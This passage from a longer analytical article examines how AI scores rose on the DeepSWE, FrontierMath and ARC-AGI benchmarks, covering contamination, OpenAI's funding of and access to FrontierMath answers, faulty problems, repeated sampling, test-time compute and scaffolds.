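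DeepSWE is better designed to check for contamination. According to Epoch AI, Datacurve wrote its 113 tasks from scratch and never submitted them to the public projects they concern. Agents work without internet access, so they have no published fix to remember or look up. However, the reference solutions average 668 lines of code, compared with 120 for Pro, so a model may score lower on DeepSWE because the tasks are longer rather than because the answers haven't leaked.

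## FrontierMath: from under 2% to saturation

Epoch AI has published only 12 of FrontierMath's problems, so models had few public solutions to memorise, unlike with SWE-bench. The best score still rose from under 2% in November 2024 to 97.6% on the hardest problems in September 2026. This rise is harder to interpret because OpenAI funded the benchmark and has most of the answers, and because about two in five problems contained errors until June 2026.

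### Unpublished problems with exact answers

FrontierMath had 350 problems before the 2026 corrections. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* sorts them by difficulty. The 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate mathematics to exploratory problems for an advanced graduate student. Tier 4, added later, has 50 research problems, some of which could take an expert weeks.

Each problem must have an answer that a program can check, such as a whole number, a matrix or a formula. One of the public samples asks for a polynomial $p$ of degree 19 such that the curve $p(x) = p(y)$ breaks into at least three pieces, not all of them straight lines. The polynomial must also have real coefficients, only odd powers, a leading coefficient of 1 and a coefficient of −19 on $x$, which leaves only one choice. The solver then calculates $p(19)$, which has 25 digits.

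Nobody will guess a number like that, but a solver who suspects that $p$ belongs to a well-known family, the Chebyshev polynomials, can calculate it without proving that no other polynomial fits. Similarly, Jay Pantone, who wrote two Tier 4 problems, said that OpenAI's models had reached valid solutions to both with numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Another problem writer thinks models get his problem wrong because they make a plausible assumption and never try to prove it.

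Some successes did not rely on shortcuts. After GPT-5.2 Pro solved a problem by the topologist Joel Hass, he suggested a harder version, which the model also solved. Still, a FrontierMath score counts only correct answers, which can be easier to find than to prove.

At launch, Besiroglu and colleagues tested six models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Leading models already scored over 90% on GSM-8K and MATH, two older sets of school and competition problems.

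| Date | System | Tester | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Best of six models | Epoch AI | under 2% | – |
| December 2024 | o3, before release | OpenAI | 25.2% | – |
| April 2025 | o3, as released | Epoch AI | about 10% | – |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 | Epoch AI | 29% | – |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | Epoch AI | – | 13% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Epoch AI | 38% | 19% |
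| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Epoch AI | – | 31% |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Epoch AI | 50% | 38% |
| June 2026, corrected problems | GPT-5.5 | Epoch AI | 85% | – |
| June 2026, corrected problems | Claude Fable 5 | Epoch AI | 87% | 88% |
| September 2026, corrected problems | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | – | 97.6% |

The first two rows come from early versions of the benchmark, before Tier 4 existed. In November 2025, Epoch AI also raised the limit on each problem tenfold, to a million tokens, because models were running out of tokens more often.

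OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* called Tier 4 saturated. The corrected version has 41 private problems, so 97.6% means the model missed one. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a leaderboard that collects scores from other sites, lists GPT-6.1 Sol first, with 100%, based on a run by Epoch AI in late September. Open math questions then became the harder test. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five systems 68 such questions. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, and the rest scored zero.

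Small differences between top scores mean little. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) found that OpenAI's launch page listed three different Tier 4 scores for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 within two days: 87.8%, 78% and 83%, or 36, 32 and 34 of 41 problems. Astra's own score did not change.

### Two scores for o3

The first large score came from OpenAI's own test. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said o3 had passed 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings", according to an article carried by BusinessGhana. Test-time compute is the computation used to answer a question with a model, rather than to train it.

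Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* offers three possible reasons for the gap between OpenAI's score and the roughly 10% that Epoch AI measured for the released o3. OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold or more computation, and it tested o3 on 180 problems, while Epoch AI used a later set of 290. OpenAI also tested a different version of o3 from the one it released. According to Candid.Technology, Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had changed the model before release to make it cheaper to run and more useful in general.

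The new problems cannot explain the whole gap. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means the system solved about 45 of them. If the larger set contained nearly all of the smaller one, a system that solved only those 45 would still have scored about 15%.

OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure from its own testing that matched Epoch AI's 10%, so extra computation and a stronger scaffold probably explain most of the difference. The gap was similar for the smaller o3-mini, for which OpenAI reported 32% when the model used Python and Epoch AI measured 11%.

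In conditions closer to ordinary use, the first jump was thus from under 2% to about 10%, and even that combined new training with longer reasoning. The expensive demonstration's 25.2% was a better guide to later scores. By October 2025, GPT-5, a model on general sale, had scored 29% in Epoch AI's own test, overtaking the demonstration within ten months.

### OpenAI's access to the answers

The o3 result drew a second complaint. Fortune (2025) reported in January that OpenAI had funded the benchmark on which it had just set the record. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems that became Tiers 1 to 3, and that it owned them.

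The contract required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before disclosing the company's role. Epoch AI asked before the November launch and received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know who was paying. Epoch AI kept the right to test any company's models and publish the results.

A held-out set, whose answers the developer has never seen, can show whether access helped. A model that has learned the answers its developer holds should do better on those problems than on the held-out ones. Epoch AI was still preparing its held-out set in January 2025, so this check was not available when OpenAI announced o3's score.

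OpenAI's eventual access to FrontierMath problems differs by tier. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI has the statements of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and the solutions to 237 of them. On Tier 4, it has the statements and solutions for 28 of the 48 private problems and neither for the other 20. Those 20 problems make Tier 4 the cleaner test, because a company that has only a problem's statement can still pay someone to solve it.

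| Model | Tiers | Solutions available to OpenAI | Solutions held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 4 | 18% | 50% |

On Tier 4, both models did better on the held-out problems, which OpenAI had never seen. Leaked answers would have the opposite effect. On Tiers 1 to 3, the models did worse on the held-out problems, but the difference was only five or six problems out of 53. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 Pro's difference was not statistically significant in either case.

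OpenAI's access to the problems may have helped its models a little, but it can't explain the rise. Even if the 10-point difference on Tiers 1 to 3 were real, the score on held-out problems would be 42%, more than 20 times the launch result. Companies without access also made large gains. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 38% on Tiers 1 to 3 before the corrections, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 87% after them.

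### Repeated attempts before o3

Before o3, o1-preview solved about 2% of the problems in one attempt and about 6% when it had eight. Trebling a score looks like a strong sign of hidden ability, but it is much less than eight attempts could have achieved. If every problem had given the model the same 2% chance, and the attempts had been independent, its pass@8 would have been

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^8 \approx 15\%.$$

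The model's successes were concentrated on a few problems. The two scores, 2% and 6%, are consistent with a model that solves about 6% of the problems roughly one time in three and never solves the others. Even a hundred attempts at each problem would leave such a model near 6%. The scores also fit other patterns, including some in which the model solves many other problems, but very rarely. The data are also thin, since 2% and 6% of a 200-problem benchmark would be only four and twelve problems.

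pass@8 did show that the headline score understated what the model could do, but it gave little idea of how far scores were about to rise. The released o3 scored about 10% in a single attempt, and the expensive version scored 25.2%. Both must have solved problems that o1-preview had failed eight times in a row.

OpenAI's next small reasoning model, o3-mini, solved under 10% of the problems in one attempt and 20% in eight. Repeated attempts again helped, but far less than they would have if the model had been equally likely to solve every problem.

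### GPT-5's 32 attempts

In October 2025, Epoch AI did 32 runs of GPT-5 on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3. It also had 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that can search the web.

| Attempts | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29% | 35% | 39% | 43% | 45% | 46% |
| ChatGPT Agent | 27% | 34% | 40% | 45% | 49% | – |

For both systems, each doubling of the number of attempts helped less than the one before. GPT-5 gained 5.4 points from the second attempt and 1.5 from the last 16, and Epoch AI estimated that its score would level off at just under 50%. On SWE-bench Lite, by contrast, SWE-agent had gained roughly the same amount from each doubling after its first few attempts, with no sign of levelling off.

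To check this, Epoch AI randomly chose ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. All 1,000 attempts failed. Epoch AI noted that a sample of ten was too small to detect a few problems that GPT-5 might still solve, but the result ruled out there being many.

Epoch AI then pooled these runs with all its others, 127 in total, and found that models had solved 165 of the 290 problems (57%) at least once. Systems from different companies had largely solved the same problems. In 32 runs, GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other system had solved, while ChatGPT Agent solved 14 such problems, probably because it could look up obscure results.

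Epoch AI estimated the ceiling for all these models by adding up the possible gains from further attempts. It allowed about 7 points for more runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent together, and another 6 for everything else. This gave a ceiling of 70%, which it thought generous because it assumed the gains would never overlap.

Epoch AI also had to allow for faulty problems. At launch it estimated that 7% of the problems contained errors, and by October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in 2%. It cautiously assumed an error rate of 10%, which left about 20% of the benchmark as sound problems that the models of the time probably could not solve.

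### How faulty items produced a false ceiling

The assumed error rate was far too low. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June, after mathematicians had checked the whole set. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 123 corrections and 5 removals in Tiers 1 to 3, and 12 corrections and 7 removals in Tier 4. These changes affect 147 of the 350 problems, or 42%.

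Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical. One public problem contained a misprint, and several models had correctly answered the question as printed. On Tier 4, a faulty grader rejected correct answers from five models until Epoch AI noticed in January 2026.

The revision left 172 of the 300 original problems in Tiers 1 to 3 unchanged, or 57%. That is also the share of the private problems that at least one model had solved by October 2025. The models may have solved nearly every problem that could be solved, rather than reached the limit of their ability.

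The later scores support this explanation. Suppose a model solves 85% of sound problems, as GPT-5.5 did on the corrected set, but gets no credit for any faulty one. On the original benchmark it would score

$$0.57 \times 0.85 \approx 49\%.$$

GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 50% on Tiers 1 to 3 a few months earlier. Corrections to the benchmark alone could explain the apparent rise to 85%. Epoch AI also reports that scores were higher across models on the new version while the ranking stayed much the same, as one would expect if the errors had lowered every model's score.

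Claude Fable 5's result shows that a strong model could solve most of the corrected problems. It failed about 37 of the 285 private problems. Even if all of those failures were on corrected problems, it solved at least 76 of the corrected ones.

Faulty problems could also explain GPT-5's 1,000 failed attempts. If nearly all the unsolved problems were faulty, then so were nearly all of the ten that Epoch AI drew, and no number of attempts would have solved them. Repeated failure alone cannot show whether a problem is impossible or just very hard for the model.

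However, the match between the two figures of 57% is probably partly a coincidence. Some faulty problems may have been solvable, because a model might have guessed what the author meant or the error might not have affected the expected answer. If models had solved a fifth of the faulty problems, about 25 of their 165 successes would have been on faulty problems, and about 26 sound problems, or 9% of the benchmark, would have remained unsolved. There would still have been a real limit, but at a much higher level than the scores suggested.

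GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% could also reflect different mixes of sound and faulty problems. The model could have reached that score by solving 87% of the sound problems and none of the faulty ones, or 75% of the sound problems and about 16% of the faulty ones. Epoch AI could settle the question by publishing which problems each model had solved before the revision and which of those Epoch AI later corrected.

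In Tier 4, by contrast, models had solved only 42% of all problems by early 2026, although the revision left 62% unchanged. About ten sound problems were still unsolved, so faulty problems were not the only obstacle.

The errors matter most for interpreting GPT-5's 32 attempts. If it solved no faulty items, it solved about 51% of the sound problems in one attempt and 81% in 32. Each doubling of attempts still adds less, but now the curve flattens because few sound problems are left to solve. Epoch AI had measured the repeated attempts correctly, but its estimate of what current models could do was too low because it had counted broken problems as hard ones.

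As on SWE-bench, faulty problems cannot explain the low score at launch. If 43% of the problems were impossible, a model that scored 2% on the whole set would have scored only about 3.5% on the rest. The same errors could have lowered GPT-5.4 Pro's score by as many as 37 points.

### More reliable answers or new solutions

A score can rise because models become more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally, or because they solve problems no earlier model had solved. In October 2025, Epoch AI proposed distinguishing the two by checking each new score against its list of problems that any model had ever solved.

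For Tiers 1 to 3, greater reliability could account for the entire rise from 29% to 50%. GPT-5.4 Pro's score amounts to about 145 problems, 20 fewer than the 165 that at least one model had already solved, though it may have solved some new ones too. The pooled results were a useful warning for these tiers because they showed, about five months in advance, that a model could reach 50% without solving any new problems.

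On Tier 4, the number of problems solved by all models together was a less helpful guide to later scores. GPT-5 Pro set the record in October 2025 by solving six of the 48 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that a second run also solved six, and that the two runs solved eight different problems between them. All models together had solved nine, or 19%. Three months later, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 in one run.

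Before GPT-5.2 Pro, models had together solved 13 problems, and the best single score was nine. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those 13 and four that no model had solved before, for a total of 15. The four new problems made up two-thirds of its six-problem improvement over the previous record.

The next gain was mostly in reliability. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 problems (38%), only one of them for the first time. For that one, it seems to have found a helpful 2011 preprint that the problem's author did not know about. The standard GPT-5.4 also reached 38% over ten attempts and solved one more problem for the first time, bringing the number of Tier 4 problems ever solved to 20.

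The corrections make it harder to tell how much of the later gains came from better models. Some problems became solvable only when Epoch AI corrected them in June 2026, so solving one of those for the first time doesn't necessarily mean that models had improved. But Tier 4 has few enough problems to set a minimum for the real gains. Claude Fable 5 solved 36 of the 41 remaining private problems, and Epoch AI had corrected at most 12 of the 41, so at least 24 of the problems it solved were unchanged. Earlier models had solved only 20 in total, so at least four of the unchanged problems were solved for the first time. GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41, which raises that minimum to eight.

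The results for Tiers 1 to 3 don't imply such a limit. Claude Fable 5 solved about 248 of those problems, at least 125 of which Epoch AI had left unchanged. Earlier models had already solved 165, so Claude Fable 5's whole score could come from solving those more reliably and from Epoch AI's repairs to other problems.

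## ARC-AGI: three versions, three rises

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. The researcher François Chollet published the first version in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), and AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. ARC Prize, a foundation he later set up with Mike Knoop, has released two harder versions. On each version, language models at first scored 5% or less, and the best now score above 95%.

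### One grid puzzle

Each puzzle in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one public puzzle, green lines cross a black background, and the rule is to fill every area the green lines enclose with yellow. People need about 30 seconds per puzzle on average, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

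An answer counts only if every cell is right. A 20-by-20 grid has 400 cells. If a model coloured each cell correctly 99% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get the whole grid right less than 2% of the time. At 99.9% per cell, it would succeed 67% of the time. Real errors are rarely independent, because a model that misunderstands the rule usually gets many cells wrong at once.

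The puzzles come in several sets. The training set and 400 harder evaluation puzzles are public. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 100 "semi-private" puzzles, which it doesn't publish but has to send to the companies' servers. Competition entries run offline on a separate private set. Models tend to score a few points higher on the public evaluation puzzles than on the semi-private ones, so readers need to know which set a score comes from to interpret it.

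### From GPT-3 to o3

GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) and *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) give the scores before and after the jump. In the table, "o3-preview" is the version of o3 that OpenAI demonstrated in December 2024.

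| Published | Model | Public evaluation set | Semi-private set |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | GPT-4o | 9% | 5% |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 12.8% | 9.5% |
| September 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 14% |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | 21.2% | 18% |
| December 2024 | o3-preview, 6 samples per puzzle | 82.8% | 75.7% |
| December 2024 | o3-preview, 1,024 samples per puzzle | 91.5% | 87.5% |
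| April 2025 | o3 as released, low effort | – | 41% |
| April 2025 | o3 as released, medium effort | – | 53% |

ARC Prize described the early history as four years of progress from 0% to 5%. That account omits Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model that scored 14%. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, scored four points higher and took over ten times as long per puzzle. The large rise came three months later, with o3-preview.

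OpenAI had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize had not yet tested a version without that training, so it could not tell how much the training had helped.

The 87.5% score also took 172 times as much computation as the 75.7% score. On the 100 semi-private puzzles, o3-preview used 33.5 million tokens with six samples per puzzle and 5.7 billion with 1,024. In both cases, each sample averaged about 56,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel. The extra computation therefore went into more attempts of the same average length, and it raised the score by about 1.6 points per doubling. By ARC Prize's revised estimate, the cost per puzzle rose from $26 to $4,560, compared with the roughly $5 per puzzle that ARC Prize had paid people.

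With six samples, o3-preview already scored 58 points higher than o1-preview, which was most of the jump. That gain came from both new training and long reasoning within each sample, and OpenAI has published nothing that shows how much each contributed.

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored much lower, as it did on FrontierMath, reaching 41% at its lowest setting. OpenAI told ARC Prize that this was a different model, adapted for chat and other products, with less computation available and no direct training on ARC-AGI. Any of these changes could have lowered the score. Even so, this general product got eight times GPT-4o's score.

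Test-time computation clearly contributed, and the best evidence comes from running the same model at different settings. Going from low to medium effort raised the released o3's score from 41% to 53% and doubled the score of o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, from 21% to 42%. At high effort, o3 returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, but they were mostly the easier ones, so ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard.

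### What search and sampling had already shown

Only language models had scored near zero on ARC-AGI-1. Conventional programs had done much better since the first public competition in 2020. Their programmers wrote a library of simple grid operations, such as rotating or recolouring a shape, and the computer tried combinations until one reproduced all the example outputs. The competition's runner-up used 50 operations.

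| Year | Method | Puzzle set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Best single program search | Private | about 20% |
| By 2023 | The two best 2020 programs combined | Private | about 31% |
| June 2024 | GPT-4o, about 8,000 programs per puzzle | 100 public evaluation puzzles | 50% |
| 2024 | Best competition entries | Private | 53.5–55.5% |
| December 2024 | Large ensemble of competition entries | Private | 81% |

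*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) reports the 31% and doubts that this kind of search would ever come close to human performance. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) says that brute-force search could already have reached 49% in 2020. So a computer could solve about half the puzzles without much intelligence, although that didn't indicate when language models would solve them.

The best 2024 entries used another method, briefly training a neural network on each puzzle's examples before answering it. The 81% is the share of puzzles such entries could solve in combination, but ARC Prize published it alongside o3-preview's scores, too late for it to serve as a warning.

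*Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (Greenblatt, 2024) was a better warning, published in June 2024. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had GPT-4o write about 8,000 short Python programs for each puzzle. He kept the programs that reproduced the example outputs, ran them on the new grid and submitted the three most common answers. The method solved 50 of 100 randomly chosen puzzles from the public evaluation set, with a standard error of five points. With two answers per puzzle instead of three, it would have solved 48. GPT-4o scored 9% on the full public set when it answered directly.

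pass@k normally shows what a system could score if someone with the answer key picked out its successes. On ARC-AGI the system can do most of this itself, because the examples show which programs are probably right. That makes repeated sampling unusually effective on these puzzles.

Greenblatt found that each doubling of the number of programs added about three percentage points. His best prompt solved 34% of the puzzles with 2,048 programs, which is eleven doublings from one. If that trend held from the first program, a single program would have solved about 1%. GPT-4o would have looked incapable of the task, although it could write a correct program for a third of the puzzles with enough tries.

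Published data on near misses are scarce. ARC Prize's reports on o1 and o3 score only whole grids, and the closest thing to partial credit is one step in Greenblatt's method. He took the 12 most promising programs for each puzzle, showed GPT-4o how their output differed from the correct examples, and asked it to revise them. This solved about a fifth of the remaining puzzles and raised the score from 37% to 50%. The revisions took about 3,000 more programs. By his own trend, writing that many from scratch would have added only two points, so most of the gain came from programs that were already nearly right.

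Counting correct cells would be a less useful measure because the answer to many puzzles is mostly a copy of the input, so a model that changed nothing would get most cells right. ARC Prize published o3-preview's attempts on the public puzzles, so anyone can calculate this score for that model.

### Chollet's break and Greenblatt's trend

Chollet considered o3-preview qualitatively different from earlier language models. Writing for ARC Prize, he said that giving GPT-4 more computation could not have produced the same results. In his view, earlier models retrieved and applied learned patterns but could not combine them into a new procedure for an unfamiliar puzzle. He thought o3 built such procedures by searching through many possible chains of reasoning, though he acknowledged that he was speculating about how it worked.

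Greenblatt had argued in June that GPT-4o could already do some of this. He set out three claims that cannot all be true:

- Solving half the puzzles takes at least a little learning during the test.
- Choosing among a few thousand programs does not itself count as learning.
- Language models never learn during a test.

He rejected the third. A defender of Chollet's view could reject the first, because brute-force search also solves about half the puzzles without learning anything. Greenblatt replied that a few thousand random Python programs would solve practically none of them, so GPT-4o must have been proposing programs close to the right one. Another objection is that Greenblatt, not GPT-4o, devised the strategy of writing programs and testing them on the examples, and spent six days on it.

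ARC Prize knew of Greenblatt's trend when it tested o1-preview in September 2024, and noted that OpenAI had found a similar one for o1 on competition mathematics. It gave the trend little weight because any brute-force search produces such a curve, and solving ARC-AGI this way would require more than 100 million programs per puzzle. It suggested that future systems might use deep learning to guide the search, and Chollet later described o3 in similar terms.

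The sampling trend correctly predicted that scores would rise but greatly overestimated how many samples a high score would require. Greenblatt calculated that his method would need about two million programs per puzzle to reach 70%. Six months later, o3-preview scored 75.7% with six samples. Each of those samples was very long and the puzzle sets were different, but the gap is large enough to support Chollet's claim that something other than the amount of sampling had changed.

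The released o3's result supports Greenblatt. It scored 53%, and *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* reports 53.6% for a system using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary language model, which wrote programs, tested them on the examples and used the best ones as the starting point for new ones. This comparison suggests that OpenAI's new training enabled the model to do by itself what had previously required an elaborate scaffold. But neither search method came near o3-preview's 75.7%, and because OpenAI used the training puzzles, it is hard to say what produced the difference.

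Greenblatt also gave a 70% chance that three top engineers, with a year and $10 million of computation to train GPT-4o, could match typical people on the evaluation puzzles for under $100 per puzzle. He guessed that typical people would score about 70%. OpenAI's o3-preview passed that level within six months at about $26 per puzzle, although OpenAI may not have started from GPT-4o. Greenblatt had thought poor vision was an especially large weakness, but o3-preview used only text.

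### ARC-AGI-2: from 3% to over 90%

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It kept the grids but made the rules harder, often by combining several in one puzzle. People take about five minutes per puzzle on average, up from 30 seconds. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) lists the benchmark's design goals, which included resisting brute-force search and giving a wider useful range of scores.

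Early scores on ARC-AGI-2 were all close to zero. The released o3 scored 1.9% at low effort and 2.9% at medium effort, and o4-mini scored 1.6% and 2.3%. The extra computation that had doubled o4-mini's score on ARC-AGI-1 raised its ARC-AGI-2 score by less than a percentage point. o3 had solved about half the puzzles on ARC-AGI-1, and ARC Prize acknowledged that the older version was the more sensitive test for the time being.

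| Date | System | Semi-private score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3, medium effort | 2.9% | $2.52 |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5.1 | 17.6% | – |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's scaffold | 54% | about $30 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 52.9% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | – |
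| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | – |

The figures for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are OpenAI's, taken from IntuitionLabs' list. The last two rows come from ARC Prize's *Results*, and the others from ARC Prize's April report and ARC Prize (2025).

Higher spending doesn't explain this rise, since Claude Opus 4.5 solved 13 times as many puzzles as o3 at a slightly lower cost per puzzle. But a scaffold from the startup Poetiq, which has the model propose a solution, check it and improve it in a loop, raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% at nearly 40 times the cost. Within the month, GPT-5.2 reached almost the same score without the scaffold.

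Models had also become familiar with this kind of puzzle. They receive ARC puzzles as grids of numbers, where by convention 3 means green and 6 means magenta. ARC Prize never mentioned colours in its instructions, yet Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Gemini that reasons for longer, used the right colours in its written reasoning. ARC Prize concluded that ARC data must be well represented in the model's training. The test puzzles are private, so the model could not have memorised their answers, but a developer can generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the correct ones. ARC Prize believes something like this helped models on both versions, though it can't say by how much, or whether developers did it on purpose.

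The scores of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from July 2026, fit that suspicion. It scored 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1, almost exactly the same as the released o3, but its 10.3% on ARC-AGI-2 was more than three times o3's score. Practice on the newer puzzles would have this effect, but so would a general improvement in following several rules at once.

Scores also rose for systems with little computing power. ARC Prize's competition requires programs to run offline, and the best score on its private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in 2025 was 24.03%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won in December 2026 with 91.25% and that three other teams passed 85%.

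### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. ARC Prize published 25 of them, tests commercial models on 55, and keeps the other 55 for competitions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but isn't told what the controls do or what the goal is.

In the game cd82, for example, the player has to turn a bucket the right way round and dip it in paint to recreate a pattern in the top left corner. Eight of the 11 people who tried it completed all six levels, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

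The scoring rewards players for using few actions. If a typical person needs $h$ actions to finish a level and the system needs $a$, the system earns

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

for that level. Beating the human count earns a small bonus, which can offset weaker levels. Later levels weigh more: level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. ARC Prize ends the run when the system has used five times the human number of actions on a level. The number of actions includes any spent on exploring, but reasoning between actions is free, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out.

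These rules push partial success towards zero. In a six-level game, the possible scores look like this:

| Levels completed | Same number of actions as a person | Twice as many | Five times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 4.8% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| First two | 14% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| First three | 29% | 7.1% | 1.1% |
| All six | 100% | 25% | 4% |

A system could finish every level of every game and still score 4%.

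In one run of the game ka59, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 completed the first of seven levels and scored 2.04%. In a run of ar25, it completed the first of eight and scored 0.15%. Counting only completed levels would have given 14% and 12.5%. The scoring formula implies that Opus 4.7 used about 1.3 times as many actions as a typical person in ka59 and over four times as many in ar25.

ARC Prize gave first levels so little weight because a player can sometimes pass them by luck. In ka59, Opus 4.7 wrongly inferred that clicking teleported its character. The first level was easy enough to pass despite this mistake, but the model never passed the second.

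### How low were the launch scores?

ARC Prize published two sets of launch figures. *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (25 March 2026) gives 0.26% for "frontier AI". The April version of the paper *ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.40% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.20% for GPT-5.4 and 0.10% for Grok 4.20. The paper scores more leniently, comparing a system with the median player instead of the second best. ARC Prize estimated that its scoring changes added about half a point, enough to account for the difference.

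Opus 4.6 might have scored higher than 0.50% if the benchmark had simply counted completed levels, but it still would not have scored well. Because of the limit on actions, every completed level earns at least 1/25 of its weight, so the levels that Opus 4.6 completed carried at most 25 × 0.50%, or 12.5%, of the total weight. If all the games had six levels, that would be no more than about 30% of the levels, nearly all of them the first or second in a game.

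As with ARC-AGI-1, simpler methods had done better than language models. In a trial competition in August 2025, a small neural network that learned which actions changed the screen scored 12.58% on three hidden games. The final test used different games, so the scores are only roughly comparable.

One result in the launch paper suggested that the official scaffold was partly responsible for the low scores. On a variant of the game tr87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% with the official scaffold and 97.1% with one from Duke University, which let the model search its own history by running Python code. On another game, bp35, it scored 0% with both scaffolds. ARC Prize took this as evidence that specially built scaffolds do not carry over to new games, and kept them off its official leaderboard.

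### Failures of the model or of its memory

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 runs and their written reasoning. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% on the test and Opus 4.7 0.18%. Most often, the models identified what an action did but not how it fitted into the game. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its sixth move that one key turned the bucket and another dipped it in paint, but it still scored zero. The models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5, for example, treated the game ls20 as the arcade game Breakout. The models often failed to learn from the levels they passed.

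These runs were more informative about progress than the scores. They showed that the models already identified many of the relevant facts but failed to use them in their plans. ARC Prize attributed the failures to the models, but the scaffold may have caused some of them.

In July 2026 OpenAI looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. It found that the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each move. The model still had its past actions and some short notes, but the scaffold also dropped the oldest of these once the record passed 175,000 characters, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026).

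OpenAI then kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material instead of losing it. In OpenAI's own tests, this raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3% while using a sixth as many output tokens. The 13.3% is for the official scaffold, and may be higher than the 7.8% because OpenAI ran different games. With the new settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of cd82, a game in which no leading model had previously got past the first, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

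### From 8% to 99.9% in two months

| Date, 2026 | Model | Scaffold | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Official | 30.16% |
| 29 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own | 38.3% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | Keeps reasoning | 99.9% |

The models in between came so close together that they provided only weeks of warning. Claude Opus 5 quadrupled the record 15 days after GPT-5.6 Sol set it. By then the rise was obvious from the headline score.

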